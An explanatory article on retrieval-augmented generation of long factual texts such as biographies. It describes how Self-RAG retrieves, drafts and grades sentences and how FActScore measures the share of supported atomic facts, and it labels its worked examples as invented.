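# Retrieval-augmented generation of long factual text, and the errors that remain when the retrieved documents are correct

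## Writing long text from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to a request, and a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes an answer using those documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Without retrieval, a language model can draw only on what it learned in training, which is hard to update, and readers cannot see where its statements came from. Retrieval lets an operator switch to a newer collection of documents and lets readers look up the passages an answer is based on.

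RAG systems now write biographies, reports and other long factual texts as well as short answers. These texts contain errors, some of which remain even when the system retrieves the right documents.

### From a request to a biography

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tests a method that counts how many of a biography's statements a trusted source supports. It uses the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a person's name, which many later studies have borrowed.

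The system needs a collection to search, its knowledge source. Lewis and colleagues used a copy of the English Wikipedia from December 2018. They cut every article into separate pieces of 100 words, which gave 21 million passages. A retriever then ranks the passages against the request. Older retrievers such as BM25 do this by matching words. The one in the 2020 system turns the request $x$ and each passage $z$ into lists of numbers, $\mathbf{q}(x)$ and $\mathbf{d}(z)$, and gives a passage more weight the better the two lists match:

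$$p(z \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

A passage can rank high even if it shares no words with the request. The system keeps only the highest-ranked passages, often five or ten.

The system then assembles the prompt, which is the text that the model reads. It contains the retrieved passages, the request and usually some instructions. Lewis and colleagues trained part of the retriever together with the model that writes. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a simpler method, fetching text from Wikipedia with an off-the-shelf retriever and joining it to the question. The instructions can be strict. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) supplied ten documents and asked for about twelve sentences covering as many aspects as the documents support. They required a citation at the end of every factual sentence and forbade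 outside knowledge.

The generator, the model that writes the text, produces it one small piece at a time. Each piece depends on the prompt, the text so far, and the generator's parametric memory, meaning what it learned in training and can state without any document. Lewis and colleagues observed the effect of this memory when their system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises*. A document naming the novel strongly influenced the word "Sun", but after that word, no document had much more influence than any other. When the researchers gave the words "The Sun" to a similar model without retrieval, it completed the title. Parametric memory can be useful. On one set of questions, the RAG system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the answer. But nothing in the finished text marks which parts came from a document and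 which came from memory.

A citation is meant to point from a sentence to the passage that supports it. In a set-up like the one Tu and colleagues used, the generator also writes the citations, so both the sentences and the citations can be wrong.

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued in *SELF-RAG* that ordinary generators were not explicitly trained to follow the passages they receive, so their output was not guaranteed to agree with those passages. Their system learns to grade its sentences against the passages. To write biographies, it used the retriever's top five documents and another five from a web search.

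Many newer systems search more than once. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), describes a move from retrieving once before writing to "agentic" systems, in which the model decides when to search, writes new queries based on earlier results and chooses when to stop. This can retrieve better passages, but a generator still writes the final text from both the passages and its memory.

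### Why long text is harder than a short answer

The answer to "Where was she born?" is one fact, and one passage can be enough to establish it. The biographies that Min and colleagues collected from three commercial systems were only about 110 to 150 words long, yet they averaged between 26 and 41 atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. ChatGPT averaged 4.4 atomic facts per sentence, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. If a system gets each fact right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, a biography of 35 facts has about an even chance of containing no errors.

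Accuracy also declines as the text gets longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model working without retrieval, for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of the atomic facts were correct at 100 words, and 90.5% at 500. Min and colleagues had seen a similar decline within single biographies and suggested that early errors cause later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by putting an error in the opening sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and having the model continue. Later sentences were no less accurate than they were without the error (91.2% against 90.8%). Accuracy did fall further when the model kept writing about a single topic than when it moved between several. The researchers concluded that the model uses up its reliable facts and continues with doubtful ones. If so, retrieved documents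 should help by supplying more reliable facts, but only until those are used up too.

A system writing a long text also has to draw on several passages and leave out most of their contents. Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*, measured how well systems do this when writing reports from news articles. They derived a list of sub-questions from a human-written summary of each set of articles, then checked how many of them a text answered. When given passages that together answered every sub-question, a generator with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, wrote reports that answered only 62% to 65% of them. Tu and colleagues found something similar with another small generator. When documents were chosen with the help of an answer key, the model received more of the needed facts but did not include more of them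 in its answer.

Omissions can harm a text even when every sentence in it is accurate. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that reports that she was declared illegitimate and lost her place in the line of succession, but doesn't explain how she became queen.

### Found, supported and true

Discussions of RAG errors often run together three different matters: whether the system found the right document, whether that document supports each statement in the answer, and whether each statement is true. An invented case shows how they come apart. Suppose the knowledge source holds this passage about a botanist:

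> Marta Velling (born 1951) directed the Tarn Herbarium from 1988 to 2003 and described eleven species of moss.

Suppose also that the passage is wrong about how long Velling stayed, since she actually stayed until 2004, and that it omits a memoir she published. A system retrieves the passage and writes a biography containing these four statements.

| Statement | Does the passage support it? | Is it true? |
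|---|---|---|
| Velling described eleven species of moss. | Yes | Yes |
| Velling directed the herbarium until 2003. | Yes | No |
| Velling published a memoir. | No | Yes |
| Velling won a national science medal. | No | No |

The retriever found the page on the right person every time. A reader who has only the passage will accept the wrong date and cannot tell that the memoir is real and the medal is made up.

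A claim can be true even if Wikipedia doesn't support it. Min and colleagues took 30 statements about little-known people that ChatGPT had written and Wikipedia did not support, and checked them against the whole web. Three were true, including one that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. Wikipedia can also support a false claim. The search-based system PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, various awards for a debut. A sentence in Wikipedia supported this, but a table in Wikipedia correctly listed only one award.

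Whether a statement is "supported" depends on the source it is checked against. Zhao and colleagues point to a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not support the statement, but the film's page does. Min and colleagues deliberately chose to measure support by a stated source because sources conflict and users trust different ones. Their choice also makes checking practical, since a checker can read one whole page but not all the world's knowledge.

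*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) separates explicit support from implicit support, where a statement follows from the document without appearing in it. For example, the passage on Velling implicitly supports the statement that she was in her fifties in 2003. How far such inference may go is partly a matter of judgment. In 16% of the cases where two annotators hired by Min and colleagues disagreed about a fact, the disagreement concerned something likely that the source did not directly mention, such as whether the cricketer Jack Leach had joined the England Test team "since" an earlier event.

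Other papers use different terms for the same distinction. *Orbit AI* (2026), a study of question answering inside companies, uses "faithfulness" for whether the available evidence supports the claims in a response, and "correctness" for whether the response contains the expected answer. It measures them separately because a response can contain the expected answer and also make unsupported claims.

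### What counts as correct retrieval

Attributing an error to the writing requires ruling out retrieval as the cause. Retrieval is correct only when the passages given to the model are accurate, concern the right subject and contain the facts the request needs.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold, or seem to. The passage about Nadiadwala's awards was about the right man but was inaccurate. Names can also be confused. In Min and colleagues' data, a biography requested for John Estes describes William Estes, an actor in a television police drama. Perhaps the easiest failure to overlook is a page that is accurate and about the right person but lacks half of what the biography needs.

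Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define this last condition in *Sufficient Context*. A context, meaning the text supplied along with a question, is sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in it. A passage that only discusses the right topic is not sufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The definition counts a context as sufficient even when the answer in it is wrong, so that a system can apply the test without knowing the true answer. Correct retrieval in the strict sense also requires the context to be accurate.

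The definition suits short questions better than biographies, because almost any page about a person is enough to write a plausible biography. Judging retrieval for long text requires a list of the facts that a good answer would include, and the sub-questions of Ju and colleagues are one way to make such a list. With ordinary search, the passages answered only 39% to 56% of these sub-questions across a range of retrievers. An error in a text written from such passages may come from the search as much as from the generator.

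Retrieving some relevant text can also make a model less likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. Joren and colleagues found that the share of short questions models declined to answer fell with retrieval from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but barely changed for GPT-4o. When the context was insufficient, these 2024 models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They also answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly, partly from parametric memory and partly by lucky guesses, so requiring models to decline whenever the context is insufficient would also prevent many correct answers.

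A generator may also pad the biography of an obscure person with invented facts, because the retrieved page may have only three sentences when the request seems to call for three paragraphs. If those three sentences cover the essentials, retrieval was correct and a short biography would have been a good answer, so any invented padding is the generator's error. Min and colleagues found that the share of supported facts in PerplexityAI's biographies dropped by half as the subjects became rarer, even though the system could search the web. Short pages probably explain part of the drop, and failed searches for little-known names may also contribute.

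### Why biographies became the standard test

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain many statements, such as dates, places, offices held and films made, that a checker can mark as supported or not without much argument. Biographies also let a tester vary how famous the subject is, which matters because models learn far more about people who appear often in their training data. The researchers chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. They measured fame by how often a person appears in Wikipedia or how many views their page receives, whichever number was larger. They used Wikipedia as the knowledge source because it covers people well and seldom contradicts itself.

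Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported statements from PerplexityAI and found that five were subjective. In one, the system repeated a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as if it were fact.

The choice of biographies leaves a good deal untested. Everyone in the sample has a Wikipedia page, so the test cannot show how a system handles a person who has none. Min and colleagues rule out debatable or nuanced subjects and sources that often conflict, which excludes much of politics and medicine. They also tried the method on summaries of research papers in their own field, but with only ten prompts. One Wikipedia page usually holds most of what a biography needs, and they note that a search-based system could earn a perfect score by copying the correct page word for word. Copying one page would not work for a report that has to combine a dozen documents, so a system's score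 on biographies may be a poor predictor of how well it would write such a report.

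## How Self-RAG retrieves, writes and grades each sentence

Ordinary RAG fetches a fixed number of passages for every request and never checks the finished text against them. Self-RAG, which Asai and colleagues released in October 2023, fetches passages only when the text seems to need them. A poem about a sunset may need none, while a biography needs them almost throughout. Self-RAG also grades each candidate sentence against the passage behind it before choosing which sentence to keep.

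A single language model makes these decisions using reflection tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The researchers added reflection tokens to the vocabulary to stand for judgments, such as "relevant" or "fully supported". The model predicts a judgment the same way it predicts a word, and the probability of each judgment serves as a grade. The researchers built versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from Llama 2, a family of models that Meta had released that year.

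### The four reflection tokens

Self-RAG writes and grades one segment at a time. A segment can be any stretch of text, but in the experiments it was a sentence. Self-RAG uses four types of reflection token.

| Token | What the model bases it on | Possible values | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | The request and any text so far | Yes, no, continue | Whether the next sentence needs a new passage |
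| IsRel | The request and one passage | Relevant, irrelevant | Whether the passage holds useful information for the request |
| IsSup | The request, the passage and the sentence | Fully supported, partially supported, no support | How much of the sentence the passage supports |
| IsUse | The request and the response | 5 (best) to 1 | Whether the response is helpful and informative |

"Continue" means the model can write another sentence from the passage it already has. "No support" covers both sentences unrelated to the passage and sentences the passage contradicts, so it doesn't show whether the model invented a claim or misread the passage.

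None of the four tokens records whether a sentence is true. The instructions for grading support forbid using outside knowledge, and Asai and colleagues define usefulness as independent of factual accuracy. Even a perfect grader, given the invented passage about the botanist Marta Velling, would accept a sentence with the wrong year for her departure and reject one that mentions her real memoir.

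### Making the training data

No existing text contained reflection tokens, and labelling every sentence by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers prompted GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to produce the labels. Each type of token had its own instructions and worked examples. For Retrieve, GPT-4 had to judge whether finding documents on the web would help to produce a better response. The worked examples include a question about the capital of France, where the label is yes because looking it up could still help, and one about the area of a circle with a given radius, where the label is no.

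Under the IsSup instruction, a sentence is "fully supported" only if it is almost identical to part of the passage, and "partially supported" if it contains major information that the passage does not discuss. The instruction's worked example is looser than this rule. Its sentence lists text classification and understanding synonyms among the uses of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The passage mentions neither use, but the sentence is labeled "fully supported".

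GPT-4 produced between about 3,800 and 19,300 usable labels for each type of token. The researchers then judged only 20 cases of each type themselves, so each case changes the agreement rate by five percentage points. They agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the cases for Retrieve and for IsRel, 90% for IsSup and 80% for IsUse.

Running GPT-4 over the whole training set would have been expensive, and the results would have been hard to reproduce because OpenAI can change the model at any time. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, the critic, to imitate GPT-4's labels. The critic also started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On labels kept back for testing, it matched GPT-4 93.8% of the time for Retrieve, 93.5% for IsSup, 80.2% for IsRel and 73.5% for IsUse. On IsUse, it often confused a 4 with a 5.

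The critic then annotated 145,619 pairs of requests and responses from eleven existing datasets. About 92,000 pairs came from collections of general instructions, and the rest from tasks that require knowledge, such as answering questions or checking claims. None of the datasets consists of biographies.

For each pair, the critic first predicts whether the response needs retrieval. If it does, a program splits the response into sentences, and the critic predicts whether each one needs a passage. For each sentence that does, the program searches with the request and the sentence as the query, and the critic grades each result for relevance and support. Among the passages that are relevant and at least partly support the sentence, the program inserts the one the retriever ranked highest. If none qualifies, it inserts one of the retrieved passages at random. The response ends with a usefulness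 grade.

In these examples, the program started with a sentence and looked for a passage to match it, but when Self-RAG is in use, the model gets the passage first and has to write a sentence from it. Some of the training sentences contain details that their passages lack. One response describes primary memory as volatile, meaning that it loses its data when the power goes off. The passage beside it lists primary storage as volatile but leaves out what happens without power, and the critic graded the sentence "partially supported". Another response, about delegating tasks for an event, has a passage on software design workshops in the middle. The critic marked that passage "irrelevant", and the next sentence of the response is about a graphic designer making invitations.

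### Training the generator

The generator learns from the annotated examples by ordinary next-token prediction. Training adjusts it to give a higher probability to whatever token actually comes next. With $x$ for the request, $y$ for the response and $r$ for the reflection tokens in it, the goal is

$$\max_{\mathcal{M}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)} \log p_{\mathcal{M}}(y, r \mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the generator. The passages need separate treatment. The generator reads them as part of each example, but the program masks them from the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The generator gets no credit for predicting the words of a passage, since the retriever will supply those words later. It gets credit only for the response and the reflection tokens.

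Because the loss includes the whole response, the generator learns to produce partially supported sentences as well as the labels that mark them. Training alone therefore does little to discourage unsupported additions, so Self-RAG relies on scoring drafts during generation to limit them.

After training, the generator predicts reflection tokens itself and no longer needs the critic. The critic does all its grading before the generator is trained. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model with graded outputs, takes much more computation because a separate model scores new outputs during training. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), which runs Self-RAG for comparison, describes Self-RAG's training as partly reinforcement learning, but Asai and colleagues used only next-token prediction.

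### Writing one sentence at a time

To write a biography, Self-RAG repeats the same steps for each sentence. It begins by predicting the Retrieve token from the request and the text so far. The system could simply do whatever the likeliest value indicates. Instead, the researchers usually compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and retrieve whenever

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})} > \delta$$

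The threshold $\delta$ was 0.2 for most tasks, so the system retrieved even when the model gave "no" almost four times the probability of "yes". For a task that required citations throughout, the threshold was 0, so the system retrieved every time. An operator could raise the threshold for creative writing to make the system retrieve less often.

If the system does not retrieve, the generator writes the next sentence from its parametric memory and predicts only how useful the sentence is. It cannot grade whether the sentence is supported, because there is no passage to compare it with.

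If the system retrieves, it searches with the request and the previous sentence and takes the top few passages. The generator then processes these passages separately and in parallel. For each one, it predicts IsRel, writes a candidate for the next sentence, and predicts IsSup and IsUse for that candidate.

Self-RAG writes each draft from a single passage, which makes citation simple because it can cite that passage. However, if a sentence combines a fact found only in one passage with a fact found only in another, neither passage fully supports it, even if both facts are correct. Self-RAG can still use several passages in one biography by using a different one for each sentence.

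Each draft also comes from a different passage. The generator picks the most likely token at each step, so it writes only one draft for a given passage and preceding text. If the draft from the best passage adds an unsupported detail, the system can avoid that detail only by choosing a draft from another passage.

Choosing the best draft at every step can lead to a poor text overall, because a slightly weaker opening may allow better sentences later. Self-RAG reduces this risk with beam search over segments, keeping the two best partial texts at each step and drafting continuations of both. With five passages, the first sentence takes five drafts and every later one takes ten, so a seven-sentence biography can require 65. When the search ends, the system returns the higher-scoring of the two texts.

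Self-RAG does not reliably grade every sentence it writes under the "continue" value, even with a passage at hand. In a biography of the footballer Ronaldinho that Asai and colleagues print, the first sentence is graded "fully supported". The next two sentences, written under "continue", have no support grades, although the passage does support them. In another printed biography, of the singer G. Venugopal, a sentence under "continue" does get a grade.

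### How the system scores the drafts

The system turns the probabilities of the reflection tokens into numbers and adds them up. The relevance score is the share of probability that goes to "relevant":

$$s(\text{IsRel}) = \frac{p(\text{relevant})}{p(\text{relevant})+p(\text{irrelevant})}$$

The support score gives half credit for partial support:

$$s(\text{IsSup}) = \frac{p(\text{fully})+0.5\,p(\text{partially})}{p(\text{fully})+p(\text{partially})+p(\text{none})}$$

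For usefulness, the five grades from 1 to 5 carry the values $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $0.5$ and $1$, and the score $s(\text{IsUse})$ is their average, weighted by the probability of each grade. The total score for a draft $y_t$ written from a passage $d$ is then

$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + w_{\text{rel}}\,s(\text{IsRel}) + w_{\text{sup}}\,s(\text{IsSup}) + w_{\text{use}}\,s(\text{IsUse})$$

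The first term is the probability the generator assigns to the sentence itself, given the request, the passage and the earlier text $y_{<t}$. The default weights are 1.0 each for relevance and support, and 0.5 for usefulness.

With these weights, relevance and support can each add between 0 and 1 to a draft's score. Usefulness adds between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so it can also separate two drafts by a full point. The highest usefulness grade is for a complete and highly detailed response, whether or not the details are accurate. Relevance concerns only the passage, and the generator predicts it before writing the sentence. A relevant passage therefore raises the score of whatever the generator writes from it.

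In an invented example, Self-RAG has two drafts for the next sentence about Marta Velling. Draft A reads "Velling directed the Tarn Herbarium from 1988 to 2003" and comes from a history of the herbarium that mentions her once. Draft B reads "Velling, the leading moss expert of her generation, described eleven species" and comes from her own page, which does not rank her among experts. The generator assigns the following probabilities, and the other terms are equal for both drafts.

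| Draft | Relevance | Fully supported | Partially supported | No support | Support score | Relevance plus support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.45 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.54 |

Self-RAG chooses draft B, even though draft A correctly received a higher grade for support. This adds an unsupported claim to the biography, although the retriever found the right page.

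The half credit for partial support decides this case, since draft A would win by 1.30 to 1.29 without it. The paper's main text describes each score as the probability of the best value alone, and the half credit appears only in the appendix with the detailed calculation.

An operator can change the weights without retraining the model. In the example, a support weight of 1.5 would be just enough for draft A to win. Asai and colleagues tried different support weights on questions with long answers and found that higher weights made the citations more precise but the writing less fluent. They note that longer and more fluent text often contains more claims that its citations do not fully support.

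The system can also apply a hard constraint, which discards a draft if the generator gives it an undesirable grade such as "no support". This would not change the result for Velling. Draft B's most likely grade is "partially supported", so it would pass the filter and still be chosen. The constraint helps remove wholly unsupported sentences, but a sentence that mixes a supported fact with an invented one can pass, and such sentences are common in generated biographies. An operator could also discard partially supported drafts, but that might leave few to choose from.

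### What Self-RAG retrieves for a biography

For biographies, the off-the-shelf retriever Contriever supplied the top five passages from a 2018 copy of the English Wikipedia. The other five documents came from searching Wikipedia through a Google search service, which returns only short snippets. The researchers replaced each snippet with the introductory paragraphs of its article.

The introduction to a Wikipedia article about a person is close to a short biography, usually giving the dates, occupation and main achievements. Everyone in Min and colleagues' test has a Wikipedia page, and a web search for a name will often find it. Retrieval was therefore probably close to correct for many of the subjects, although a search can return a namesake, and an introduction leaves out much of what the rest of the article covers.

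The biography command in the code that Asai and colleagues published uses five passages rather than ten, a retrieval threshold of 0.2 and a search at most seven segments deep. It takes the passages from a file prepared in advance, because searching an index of the whole English Wikipedia requires about 100 gigabytes of memory. "Retrieval on demand" here means deciding when to use passages that are already on file. If none of them covers a period of the person's life, the program cannot run a new search for it.

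### Which parts of the system matter

Asai and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing or changing one part at a time, a procedure called ablation. They used the smaller generator and trained it on 50,000 examples instead of the full set to save time.

The researchers ran three tests. PopQA contains short questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. PubHealth consists of claims about health to be judged true or false. ASQA contains ambiguous questions that need a longer answer covering each possible meaning, and the researchers used a sample of 150. The scores below measure whether the expected answers appear in the text for PopQA and ASQA, and the percentage of correct verdicts for PubHealth.

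| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-RAG | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained without passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| Trained with one passage per example and no reflection tokens | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| No retrieval when answering | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |
| Retrieval only when the model outputs "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Only the top passage, always retrieved | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
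| No support score when choosing drafts | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

Retrieval made the largest difference on PopQA, where turning it off lowered the score by almost 21 points, but it hardly mattered for judging health claims. Training with reflection tokens mattered most for the longer answers of ASQA, where the version without them scored 14 points lower.

The model decided poorly when to retrieve on PopQA. When the system retrieved only if the model output "yes", the score was 28.3, barely above the 24.7 for no retrieval. The low threshold raised it to 45.5. The model seems to have output "yes" far too rarely on questions about little-known subjects, where a model's memory is least reliable, and the researchers' choice of threshold made up for this. The paper labels the "yes"-only version "hard constraints", but the label refers only to the decision to retrieve, not to discarding unsupported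 drafts.

Removing the support score changed results by only 1.4 points on PopQA, 0.3 on PubHealth and 1.5 on ASQA. The ASQA difference may be due to chance, since it is based on just 150 questions. These tests are also badly suited to showing what the support score does, because a response loses no points for unsupported statements.

The researchers ran none of these ablations on biographies. Self-RAG's biographies scored slightly higher than those of simpler systems with retrieval, but we can't tell from the experiments whether the support score, the choice among drafts or some other part produced that lead. To check how closely the complete system keeps to its passages, Asai and colleagues took short questions that models had answered correctly and looked for the answers in the retrieved passages. For Self-RAG, only 2% of the correct answers were missing from the passages, compared with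 15% to 20% for the general-purpose models they tested. Self-RAG evidently relied much less on parametric memory for these short answers. In a small human evaluation, annotators judged 70% of its biography outputs plausible and supported by their passages, compared with 92.5% of its PopQA outputs. Those figures leave out cases that Self-RAG itself had graded "irrelevant" or "no support".

More training data helped on some tasks. With the full training set, the smaller Self-RAG model scored 54.9 on PopQA, over nine points more than with 50,000 examples, but its PubHealth score did not improve.

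### What later systems kept

Later systems still retrieve when needed and check the result, but mostly without special tokens. The tokens require a generator trained on special data, so, as *L-RAG* (2026) points out, the method does not work with an off-the-shelf model. One alternative described there, FLARE, needs no training and triggers a search when the probabilities of the words a model produces fall below a threshold. Another, Adaptive-RAG, uses a separate classifier to estimate how complex a question is and then retrieves once, several times or not at all.

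Current agentic systems generally get similar behaviour through instructions. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes them as structurally close to Self-RAG, except that they prompt the model to search when it is uncertain and to check its answer against what it found. In Mishra and colleagues' framework, the model can choose to search, reason, use another tool or stop. Such a model also writes its own queries, whereas Self-RAG's query is always the request plus the previous sentence.

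Some systems do the checking earlier. Corrective RAG, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains it, grades the retrieved documents before the generator writes anything. It removes irrelevant sentences from the good documents and searches the web if it finds no good ones. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a system that also checks whether the retrieved knowledge is sufficient and consistent, and writes a new query if something is missing. These checks improve the material the generator reads, but they do not compare the finished sentences with that material.

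Self-RAG itself is now used mainly as a teaching example and a point of comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a short loop in which the model outputs requests for documents while writing and the program adds them to its context, but leaves out the parallel drafts and the grading. Two and a half years after Self-RAG's release, *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* ran the original 7-billion-parameter version with the same retriever and up to ten passages per query.

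## FActScore: counting the supported facts in a biography

Asai and colleagues reported Self-RAG's results on biographies as a FActScore, which Min and colleagues defined as the percentage of a text's atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. It measures factual precision. Min and colleagues counted atomic facts instead of sentences because marking a whole sentence right or wrong treats one small error like complete invention, and annotators often disagree about when to call a sentence "partially supported".

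### From a text to a percentage

To score a biography, a person or a language model splits each sentence into atomic facts. An annotator sets aside facts that are irrelevant to the request and checks the others against Wikipedia. With $N_y$ for the number of atomic facts in a biography $y$, and $S_y$ for the number of those that the knowledge source supports, the biography's score is

$$f(y) = \frac{S_y}{N_y}$$

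The score of a system $\mathcal{M}$ is the average over a set of requests $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\text{FActScore}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\left[f(\mathcal{M}_x) \mid \mathcal{M}_x \text{ responds}\right]$$

The condition at the end leaves out every request that the system declined to answer.

In an invented example, a system writes the text below about Marta Velling. The knowledge source is the passage quoted earlier, which gives her year of birth, her years at the Tarn Herbarium and her eleven species of moss.

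> Marta Velling, born in 1951, is a botanist who directed the Tarn Herbarium from 1988 to 2003. She described eleven species of moss and won the Harrow Medal, an award for field scientists.

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Velling was born in 1951. | Supported |
| Velling is a botanist. | Supported |
| Velling directed the Tarn Herbarium. | Supported |
| Her time as director began in 1988. | Supported |
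| Her time as director ended in 2003. | Supported |
| Velling described eleven species of moss. | Supported |
| Velling won the Harrow Medal. | Not supported |
| The Harrow Medal is an award for field scientists. | Irrelevant |

The passage supports six of the eight facts, so the score is 75%. The last fact is irrelevant because it only elaborates on an unsupported one.

The score depends on how finely the annotator splits the text. Treating the directorship and its dates as one fact would leave four supported facts out of six, or 67%. The score also depends on whether the irrelevant fact is counted. Min and colleagues say irrelevant facts are to be removed from the biography, which would make the score six out of seven, or 86%. But their published percentages add up only if irrelevant facts stay in the total, so in practice an irrelevant fact lowers the score as much as an unsupported one.

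### What the formula assumes and leaves out

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact. This is mostly true for biographies. When two annotators labelled the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which system wrote the biographies. Some facts are still debatable, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article includes the word "inventor", but he commercialized the metal detector rather than inventing it.

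The formula also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong year of birth lowers the score no more than a wrong detail about a minor film. The remaining assumption is that information in the knowledge source doesn't conflict or overlap. Wikipedia gives both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, so the verdict on either date depends on which passage the checker reads.

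The formula does not measure factual recall, so a system can raise its score by declining requests about obscure people or by writing only what is easy to get right. The page for Min and colleagues' scoring software lists scores of 46.6% for Vicuna and 47.7% for Alpaca, two open models from 2023 with 13 billion parameters each. Vicuna averaged 51 facts per biography and Alpaca 17, so Vicuna's biographies contained about three times as many of both supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the average number of facts and the share of declined requests with every score.

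The formula has no penalty for short texts, but the released program does. In the code published by Min (2023), the program multiplies the score of a biography with $n$ facts, where $n$ is ten or fewer, by

$$\exp\left(1 - \frac{10}{n}\right)$$

The text about Velling has eight facts, so the multiplier is 0.78 and the score falls from 75% to 58%. Ten facts correspond to roughly two sentences, and according to the software's documentation, the penalty usually leaves the ranking of systems unchanged. Users can turn the penalty off, and the program also reports the score without it. According to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages, the penalty was added to an existing program and is similar to one in BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Scores for very short texts may therefore differ between studies that used different versions.

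The program also marks each fact only as supported or not, with no label for irrelevant facts. Unless the user turns on the check for refusals, the program may split an apology for not knowing the person into "facts" and score them.

### The human study

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both made by OpenAI, wrote from parametric memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web. InstructGPT also split each text into atomic facts, and annotators corrected the results, merging facts in 34% of cases and splitting them further in 18%. Freelance fact-checkers then labelled every fact, for about $4 per biography.

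The paper gives the share of each label across all requests, including those a system declined. Dividing these shares by the share of requests answered gives the breakdown of the biographies that the systems actually wrote:

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Atomic facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported (FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
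| Not supported | 43.4% | 32.1% | 12.2% |
| Irrelevant | 14.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

PerplexityAI's score surprised the researchers, since copying the right Wikipedia page would have earned 100%.

Irrelevant facts account for 16.3 of the 28.5 points missing from PerplexityAI's score, more than unsupported facts do. About a quarter of its biographies contained material that was irrelevant in its own right, rather than because it elaborated on an unsupported fact, compared with about 1% for the other two systems. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, including some about a namesake. Without the irrelevant facts, it would score about 85% and ChatGPT about 65%. The remaining unsupported facts include claims that contradict Wikipedia, claims missing from it and copied opinions.

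These results are for systems from 2022 and 2023. In Zhao and colleagues' later test, more than 90% of the facts in GPT-4o's biographies were correct even without retrieval, though the two tests are not directly comparable.

### Replacing the annotators with a model

Min and colleagues then scored 6,500 biographies of 500 other people, written by twelve language models and by humans. Human checking would have cost about $26,000, so they built an automatic estimator. InstructGPT splits the text into atomic facts. For each fact, a retriever selects five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. The estimator then prompts a judge model with the passages, the fact, and the question "True or False?".

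The researchers tried ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as judges. They also tried judging without passages and adding a word check, which hides each word of the fact in turn and measures how likely the hidden word is given passages from Wikipedia. The combined version accepts a fact only if both the judge and the word check do. For example, Inst-LLaMA accepted the unsupported claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, an error the researchers attribute to a bias linking names to nationalities. The word check rejected the claim because Wikipedia calls him Canadian.

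The table shows how many percentage points separated each estimate from the human score.

| Estimator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 7.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| ChatGPT without passages | 39.6 | 31.7 | 3.3 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages | 14.1 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages and word check | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |

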